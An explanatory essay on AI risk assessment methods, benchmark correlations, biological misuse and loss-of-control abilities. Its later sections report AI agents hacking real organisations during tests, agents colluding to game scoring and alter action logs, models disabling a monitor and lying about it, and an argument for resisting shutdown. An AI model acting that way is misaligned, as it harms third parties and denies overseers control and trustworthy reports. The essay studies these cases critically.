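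Limits are also harder to enforce on a chatbot than on a car. A car can detect that it is dark or raining, but a chatbot may receive identical questions from a student and a poisoner. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past some models' filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate research.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear safety engineers work through the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this method for general-purpose AI. An assessor using their method starts with a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its means of acting (such as access to other software) and the parts of society it could affect.

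The assessor imagines each item at the highest level plausible for the system, keeps everything else the same, and asks what harms would become possible. The assessor then traces the steps from the item to a harm, rates the severity from 1 to 6, and places the likelihood in a broad band. A spreadsheet combines the ratings into a report card.

Unlike the 2020 grid world, this method covers harms from success as well as failure. Ordinary accuracy tests detect only the failures.

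Wisakanto and colleagues give up depth for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable when nobody knows where the worst risks are, but the resulting estimates may be badly wrong. If a route to harm has four steps and an assessor's estimate of each step's probability is ten times too low, the estimate for the whole route is 10,000 times too low. Nuclear engineers can limit such errors with data on past equipment failures, but AI assessors have little comparable data. The method requires assessors to write down their assumptions and discuss large disagreements, which makes a bad estimate easier to challenge.

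The report card also includes only the scenarios that people wrote down. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and the most detailed level of their taxonomy gives examples that assessors can add to. Using the taxonomy is still better than starting with nothing, although Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that taxonomies can look more complete than they are.

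### Safety cases that argue from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could make one. The simplest argument it describes is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody restrains it. This seems to remove the need to list the system's uses, because a system that is unable to cause a catastrophe cannot cause one in any use.

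To make the argument, a red team (people who act as attackers) thinks of strategies for causing the catastrophe. The team then designs substitute tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do. If the model fails at these tasks, even after extra training on them, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the strategies either.

Attackers' strategies, like a model's uses, are hard to list completely. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, partly because users can build software around a model that makes it more capable. The developer therefore has to argue that the red team is roughly as inventive as the attackers. That claim is plausible for a narrow model with few skills to combine, but much less so for a general one with millions of users.

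Wisakanto and colleagues add that one weak claim can undermine a whole safety case. If an argument depends on six independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. Developers may also be tempted to define the setting too narrowly, which leaves awkward risks outside the argument.

It is becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing serious harm. Casper and colleagues reported in July 2026 that several developers' tests no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Those developers have to argue instead that their safeguards will hold or that their models will behave well. Both arguments still require testers to anticipate what users and the models might do.

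### Company frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The frameworks focus on a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and set levels of AI ability at which the company will add safeguards.

The frameworks affected several releases that year. OpenAI applied its "high capability" safeguards for the first time, to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level but could not rule it out.

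Nobody can test for everything, and the tests are imperfect, so it makes sense to test for the worst dangers first and to take precautions when the results leave doubt. But the frameworks offer little protection against a severe danger that is not on the list. They can also miss smaller but common harms. For example, a model could pass every test for help with weapons and still flatter vulnerable people into harming themselves.

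Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds measure ability rather than risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Showing that a model can answer expert questions about viruses does not produce such a figure. The risk also differs if one company offers the model only to vetted laboratories and another offers it to everybody, even though the model's ability is the same.

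### Finding hazards after release

Since no list will include every hazard, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. Someone trying to misuse a model needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every request.

Monitoring can also reveal hazards that nobody had thought of. Casper and colleagues cite research on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Monitoring is much less useful against a harm that is severe the first time it happens, or one caused by a model that people run on their own computers.

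### General and specialised systems in biology

General and narrow AI systems may contribute to biological misuse in different ways. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes large language models from biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. Language models may enable more people to do harm by making existing knowledge easier to use. Design tools may increase the worst harm an expert can do, because they could make it possible to create agents more dangerous than any found in nature.

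| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can do large-scale harm | More people can do the same harm |
| **With design tools** | Experts can do worse harm | More people can do the worse harm |

Sandbrink described these risks as largely speculative in 2023. The evidence is now stronger, though still incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early studies found that AI had little or no effect on people's performance on tasks related to biological weapons, but a more recent study, which used harmless substitute tasks, found that AI helped substantially compared with the internet alone.

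Making a weapon takes much more than good answers to questions. It also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that benchmarks do not show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it to long, complex tasks. Few earlier studies looked at hands-on laboratory work, and most of those were very small or short.

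Evidence on biological design tools also suggests that AI could increase the greatest harm possible. Researchers recently used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus, the first genome-scale design by AI. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and AI-generated designs often fail when scientists test them. Bengio and colleagues count such models, including AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, so they differ from language models in degree rather than in kind.

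General agents can now operate the specialised tools themselves. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) describes a language model that runs a suite of protein design software. It matched leading specialised AI models on one kind of design problem and outperformed human experts on another, where specialised models have too little data.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general models on a protein design project with potential for misuse. Seven refused to do any of it. The two best, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, outscored human experts at planning the project and choosing among finished designs, while the experts did at least as well at operating the design tool.

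Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that succeeded at least once on each of the project's eight practical steps. Multiplying its success rates gives it about a 3% chance of completing all eight in a row. But both models date from 2025, and Gemini's low figure comes entirely from four difficult steps. A model that succeeded 90% of the time on each of those four steps, and always on the other four, would complete the project about two times in three.

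Sandbrink expected language models and design tools to come together in this way. Cai and colleagues note that risk assessments have mostly examined them separately. An assessor could correctly find that a language model cannot design dangerous proteins and that a design tool is too difficult for novices, yet miss what a novice could do with both.

### When the narrow system is more dangerous

Some evidence suggests that specialised tools need more attention than general models. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A general model can also refuse a request because of what the user seems to want, as seven models did in a study by Cai and colleagues, whereas a design tool often receives only technical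 data, which may reveal nothing about the user's purpose.

The same problem exists in chemistry. In an early demonstration, researchers took a tool for designing less toxic molecules and, with trivial changes, used it to design more toxic ones. Laws and treaties make it difficult to study how well such designs would work, so the size of this danger is uncertain.

Narrow systems can also kill by malfunctioning. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but US investigators found that its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

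A narrow system can therefore be deadly if it is very good at one dangerous task or controls a heavy vehicle. But assessors could have found each of these hazards by asking an obvious question: "What if somebody wants the opposite result?" for the first, and "What if somebody crosses the road here?" for the second. For a general model, they would have to ask such questions about every use and every tool a customer might connect to it.

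## Abilities that rise together and loss of control

Some harms are possible only when several skills are combined. How often one system has all of them depends on whether systems that are good at one thing also tend to be good at others. Test results suggest that they do, but researchers disagree about the cause, and the cause affects what anyone can infer about dangerous abilities.

### One number for many tests

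Suppose researchers give ten tests to fifty models and put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis, which one proposal for the EU's AI rules also uses, summarises such a table. The researchers put all the tests on the same scale and find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.) The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

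If every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the total variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For ten tests, the first component accounts for 10% of the variance if the tests are uncorrelated, 55% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 100% if every pair has a correlation of 1. In the last case, a single number describes each model's results completely.

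Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put AI models in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. The calculation estimates the curves and index values together, so nobody sets a benchmark's difficulty by hand. The scale has no maximum and is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

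Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and similar in size. Only one other component stood out from random data, and only barely. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with the results of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

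### Why the scores agree

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only improve them all at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers supply all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

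The difference matters for safety because, in a deep world, a company that makes its model better at programming also makes it better at planning a poisoning, whereas in a contingent world the company could leave that ability out. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

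Two abilities can also be correlated because both improve over time. Suppose models' average scores in chess and in French both rise by 10 points a year. Among the models of any one year, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over six years of models, the correlation is 0.74. Epoch AI similarly warns about its own figures that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Results on one of its tests cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

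Whether this is a flaw depends on how the trend is used. Whatever its cause, the trend can help predict whether next year's models will be better at both hacking and biology. But estimating a new model's skill at biology from its skill at programming requires knowing how the two are related among models of the same age.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time from data on 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. It still accounted for 77% after Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from each benchmark, so most of the agreement between benchmarks does not come from steady improvement over time.

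Model size may also explain why abilities rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of published results and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to represent size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model that treated size separately from ability. This suggests that the factor reflects a model's size rather than a single faculty inside it. The correlation between abilities is still real, since larger models are better at many things.

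Earlier studies also disagree on the number of factors. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac found one factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. In 2023, Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These results conflict less than they seem to, because three correlated factors can fit much the same data as one general factor with smaller ones beneath it.

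### Has the general factor weakened?

The fall in Krakauer's title refers to changes between periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released over roughly the next six months. Krakauer attributes this to companies beginning to specialise in reasoning, tools or programming, after they had all followed the same approach of training larger models on more data. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models.

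The evidence for a fall is weak. Each of the two main periods has only seven models with complete results. By the formula above, a share of 77% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71, and 92% corresponds to 0.90. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.09 to 0.95, which includes 0.90. The earlier period was also about twice as long, so the effect of time could be larger. Average scores rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the models' scores to differ.

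Krakauer also removed the first component and looked at the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the component produces negative correlations on its own. When all the weights are about equal, as they were here, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below it on others. With five tests of similar remaining variation, this makes the average correlation −1/4, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

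The pattern in this leftover variation may still be meaningful. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems correlated with writing code. But a second factor was not statistically significant in any sample large enough to test, while the first, general factor was significant in all of them. A general factor therefore existed among the models of 2023 and 2024, but whether it has since weakened is an open question.

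### General scores and dangerous abilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether general ability predicts dangerous knowledge. They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used the first component as a capability score. They compared it with results on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Their own tables show these figures as negative, because they gave models higher marks for knowing less.)

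Knowledge useful for weapons correlated with general ability about as strongly as scores on the ordinary tests did. The first component accounted for 71% of the variation in those tests, which implies a typical correlation of √0.71, or 0.84, between the component and each test.

The models are now mostly of historical interest. They ranged from very small to some of the largest then available for download, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier than carrying out an attack.

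Tests of how models tend to behave gave mixed results. More capable models knew more about everyday ethics (a correlation of 0.82), but they were also more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer (0.67) and slightly worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may track capability while tests of tendency may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each case.

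More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If one ability determined performance in every field, the best open-weight models should trail the best closed models by about the same time in each. According to Epoch AI, they trailed by an average of four months on the overall index between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

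The lag can also differ within one field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the open model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tests of particular skills, and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. The lag was six to ten months in 2025.

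These differences are modest, and the figures come from different models and dates. Developers of open models may also tune them more to well-known benchmarks, in which case the true overall lag is longer than four months. A general score is therefore a fair first estimate of how well a model can hack, but it may be off by a few months. That is a large part of the time defenders have before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

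General scores also miss sudden advances in one field. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software flaws into working attacks. A low general score is also weak evidence of what a specialised system can do, since a protein design tool would fail nearly every test in the general index.

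### When a harm needs several skills

Suppose a harm requires five skills, and each skill appears in half of all systems. If the skills are independent, about 3% of systems, or (1/2)⁵, have all five. If the skills always occur together, 50% do. Studying each skill separately would not reveal this difference.

The table's entries for correlations in between are based on the assumption that every skill is normally distributed across systems and that every pair of skills has the same correlation. A system counts as having a skill if it is in the top half of systems for that skill.

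| Correlation between skills | Systems with all five skills | Systems with all seven skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 13% |
| 0.73 | 26% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Correlation has a larger effect when the skills are rare. If only a tenth of systems have each of the five skills, one system in 100,000 has all five when the skills are independent, compared with one in ten when they are perfectly correlated.

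Low correlation between skills protects people less when there are many different systems. If there are five systems, and what each can do is unrelated to what the others can do, the chance that at least one has all five skills is 15% when the skills are independent and 97% when they always occur together. With a hundred such systems, the chance is 96% even when the skills are independent.

When skills are correlated, a test of one also provides evidence about the others. If they are unrelated, an assessor has to test all five. But correlated skills may also improve together, so that a system goes from lacking most of them to having all of them within a few months. When skills develop separately, the slowest one can delay the harm for years.

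### The abilities loss of control would require

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that researchers consider relevant to it, but experts do not agree on which combination of them, or what level of ability, would be enough.

| Ability | What it involves |
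|---|---|
| Acting as an agent | Making plans and carrying them out with tools, despite obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs, including about its own aims |
| Theory of mind | Working out what people believe and want |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its setting, such as whether it is in a test |
| Evading oversight | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
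| Persuasion | Convincing people to do or believe something |
| Replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

No narrow system has abilities this varied, so a loss of control of this kind seems to require some generality, though not competence at everything. A system could have all seven abilities without any talent for music or geometry. The physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly attributes the danger of AGI to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

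If half of all systems had each ability, between 0.8% and 50% would have all seven, depending on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Nobody has measured that correlation, and the figure of 0.73 for ordinary benchmarks is at best a rough guide to it. Some of the abilities overlap, because a system that cannot tell what people believe will struggle to deceive them. But Epoch AI's second component and AISI's long tests suggest that skill at acting as an agent varies partly independently of other abilities.

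Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems had shown these abilities only in simple forms, mostly in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and later made false statements about it. Agents still failed on long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. Events later that year made part of this judgement out of date.

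The list also mixes abilities with tendencies. It defines deception and evasion of oversight as behaviours, but a system may be able to deceive people and never do so. Bengio and colleagues treat the tendency as a separate condition. The system must have the abilities and tend to use them harmfully, and people must put it where it has the opportunity. Generality probably makes the last condition easier to meet, since a company is likely to give more accounts, tools and permissions to a system that can do many jobs.

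### The argument from almost any goal

Some philosophers and AI researchers expect the harmful tendency to follow from simply having a goal. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it keeps running and has more money, computing power and information. Self-preservation and acquiring resources therefore help with very different goals, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

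A small calculation shows how this works for shutdown. Suppose an agent will achieve its goal with probability p if it stays on, and its operators will switch it off early with probability s. If it does nothing about this, its chance of success is p(1 − s). If it resists, and resistance works with probability r, its chance is p(1 − s + sr). Resistance therefore adds

p × s × r

With p at 0.9, s at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the chance of success rises from 72% to 81%. The formula does not depend on the goal, so the gain is the same whether the agent is trying to cure a disease or sell shoes, as long as it has to be running to succeed.

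Ability also matters in the formula, because r is close to zero for a weak agent, which makes resistance pointless. A chess program would win more games if nobody ever switched it off, but its model of the world contains only the board, so it cannot plan to prevent a shutdown. An agent that understands computers, companies and people could at least consider doing so. On this argument, a harmful tendency may remain hidden until the system is general enough for the tendency to be useful.

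The main objection is that being able to do something does not imply a tendency to do it. Most locksmiths never break into houses, although they can. The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about its goal and so loses nothing by resisting shutdown. If it also cares enough about following its operators' instructions, what it loses by resisting exceeds p × s × r, and it accepts shutdown. A system whose task ends after a minute has little reason to plan for its survival. Developers also do not pick goals at random from all possible ones.

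Ren and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning about what an AI will want were poor guides to how models scored on safety tests. They describe an argument very similar to the one for self-preservation but with the opposite conclusion, that cooperation is useful for almost any goal and so smarter AI systems will form alliances with people. Their criticism applies to confident predictions of both self-preservation and kindness.

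Developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend, so the objection does not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that was trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but the answers did not improve. A system with no tendency of its own to escape control could also do so because somebody ordered it to.

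The argument therefore gives a reason to expect some agents to seek power, but it does not establish how likely they are to do so. That likelihood depends on how developers train them, and the best evidence is what agents do when they have the opportunity to seek power.

### Agents that entered real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of these cases, each with a different victim. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products.

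TechSpot reports that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Most of those runs may have offered no route to a real system, so this rate does not measure how often the models misbehave when they can. Estimating that would require dividing six by the number of runs that offered such a route.

By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident and published an assessment of all four. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to conduct its own investigation.

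METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger case at OpenAI, drawing on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent there. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They also worked for days to get the scoring system to accept cheating, and tried to alter records of their actions.

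The agents went beyond the simple laboratory examples of February by combining planning, coordination and attempts to evade oversight, and they kept going for days. Because they acted as a group, harm may be possible even when no single system has every skill required. An assessor who tested only one agent could have missed what hundreds could do together.

The incidents are more mixed as evidence of a tendency to seek power. None of them was a loss of control in the sense above, since people could still stop the agents, and there is little sign that the agents wanted to survive or gain resources for their own sake. OpenAI's agents sought access and information because these helped with a test, which is a mild form of instrumental convergence. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* relays the objection that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have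 hacked anyone without prompting. The objection is partly fair, because the tests did ask for hacking, but nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A system that treats real organisations as part of an exercise can do serious harm even if it has no wish to escape.

The incidents also show that the tendency can differ between models. Among the models in Anthropic's first three incidents, only the most recent recognised that its target was real and stopped without being told, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted. Anthropic warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison and cannot show whether newer models are generally more careful. In 2024, by contrast, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models behaved worse on flattery.

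## Whether success on hard tasks implies success on easy ones

When abilities are correlated, a test of one skill is evidence about another. Within a single skill, people similarly infer success on easy tasks from success on hard ones. For example, they assume that someone who can do calculus can add two numbers, so they don't check. AI systems would be much easier to control if this inference were safe for them too, because people could supervise only the hard tasks.

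Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 10,000 claims a month, and the model gets 100 wrong. If all the errors are among the 500 most complicated claims, staff can review every error by checking those 500. If the errors are scattered at random, checking 500 claims will turn up about five. Staff would have to check all 10,000 to find the rest, so the model would save them little work.

### Errors on easy questions in 2024

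*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for a region of trusted difficulty in 32 language models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were raw models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

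| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How obscure the city is |
| Science | Answer basic to graduate-level multiple-choice questions | People's ratings |
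| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as an agenda | Amount of text and editing |

The study converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" rates 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 rates 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" rates 50. These ratings are expectations, mostly from non-experts, but people rely on such expectations when they decide which tasks to delegate. Each model answered every question in 15 different wordings. Software sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals and text that does not answer the question.

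All the models did worse as questions became harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But the models were unreliable even on easy questions. The one clear exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after adjustment for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty.

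Zhou and colleagues used the 2021 generality metric to measure how closely success followed difficulty. The models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the raw models but scored lower on generality.

Models also began to give wrong answers to questions they would once have avoided, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models were rarely much more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones, so users could not take an answer as a sign that the model could handle the question.

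Whether this makes the newer models "less reliable" depends on how people use them. Suppose an old model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and avoids the other 60, while a new one answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. The new model makes twice as many errors, but 60% of its answers are right, compared with 50% of the old model's. Much of the old avoidance came from raw models producing text that didn't answer the question, rather than from caution, though users could easily see that such text was useless.

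In a separate experiment, participants judged whether models' answers were correct and often accepted plausible but wrong answers to questions they could recognise as hard. The risk that a model would err and a person would miss the error was low only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to check.

### Reasoning models since 2024

Newer models make far fewer errors overall, but they still fail at some trivial problems. The number of steps in a task may now predict failure better than its apparent difficulty does. Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2024 study on the models of 2026, so the evidence comes from smaller and more varied tests.

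The 2024 study left out models that reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection shows that the failures still occurred but not how often.

*EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, has results for eleven models, including the recent Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every model did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones, by between 0.6 and 18.1 percentage points, but the gap was statistically clear for only one, a weaker model. This is encouraging for hard problems, but it also means that the label "easy" is a poor guide to where the remaining errors are.

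The number of steps in the solution was more informative. Each additional step raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, so a model that fails 5% of problems of one length would fail about 12% of those with five more steps. This estimate pools all eleven models, and the effect was clear in only three of them individually.

The number of steps in a task predicts a model's success less well across different kinds of task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a reasoning model almost always solved a 31-move version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves.

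*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) found a similar discrepancy between kinds of puzzle. It measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text models produced while reasoning. Within one family of puzzles, such as mazes, the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The study measured effort rather than failure, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model that can do difficult arithmetic can also do a maze. Correlations between models were high, at 0.76 to 0.88, so one model's effort may be a better guide to another's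 than a person's intuition is.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes a strict test of where a model can be trusted. A model's "zero-error horizon" is the largest problem size up to which it gets every problem right. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, got every multiplication right up to 126 × 126 but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. It could tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s for every string of up to four digits, but failed on 11000.

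Sato asked for the answer alone, without written reasoning or a calculator, so this test is harsher than ordinary use. However, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons first still often misjudged whether a short row of brackets was balanced. The horizon also ends at the first mistake, even if mistakes are rare. A model that erred at random once in 10,000 problems would, on average, make one mistake among the multiplications up to 100 × 100.

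Models with the same average accuracy can have different horizons. Two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 both got 98.6% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller had a horizon of 33 and the larger 42. Another Qwen2.5 model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how Sato phrased the question, so a cautious user would rely on the lowest figure.

### Average success and consistency

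All these tests measure which tasks a model fails. An agent can also fail a task today that it completed yesterday, and its average success rate does not distinguish this inconsistency from consistent failure on particular tasks. The table compares two imaginary agents that each succeed 80% of the time.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | Has an 80% chance on every task |
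| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |

People can learn which tasks not to give the steady agent, because it fails on the same ones each time. The erratic agent can fail on any task, however easy it looks, but running it again often helps if somebody can recognise a good result. If a company reported only whether an agent succeeded at least once in five runs, the erratic agent would look nearly perfect.

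Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency between runs in all 15 models they tested. They combined consistency with how well a model's performance holds up when conditions change and how well its confidence predicts its success to produce one reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their reliability score rose only moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. Some models were less consistent on easier GAIA tasks than on harder ones. This may only be because they failed the hardest tasks every time, which also counts as consistent.

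The problem also appears in professional work. *Beyond accuracy* describes a test of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessments, with three runs each. Several were flawless whenever they finished but failed completely on at least one run, so anyone who had tried them only once might have ranked them among the best.

### Predicting success with an assessor

An assessor like those in PredictaBoard may be able to find a safe region even if neither difficulty nor past success marks one out. The ADeLe study by Zhou and colleagues gave its assessor each question's demands on 18 scales and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The assessor, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned from a model's past results which demands tend to make that model fail.

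The study reports the assessor's accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. A model's average benchmark score does no better than guessing, because it gives every question the same estimate.

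The table shows averages over 15 models. The "new" columns cover questions from tasks or whole benchmarks that were not in the assessor's training data.

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of the question's words, converted to numbers | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

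The rated demands have their largest advantage over other predictors on unfamiliar material, which matters most for a general-purpose model. On familiar tasks, their predictions had an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for the reasoning model o1. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. That shortage will be worse for the models of 2026, which are far stronger than o1.

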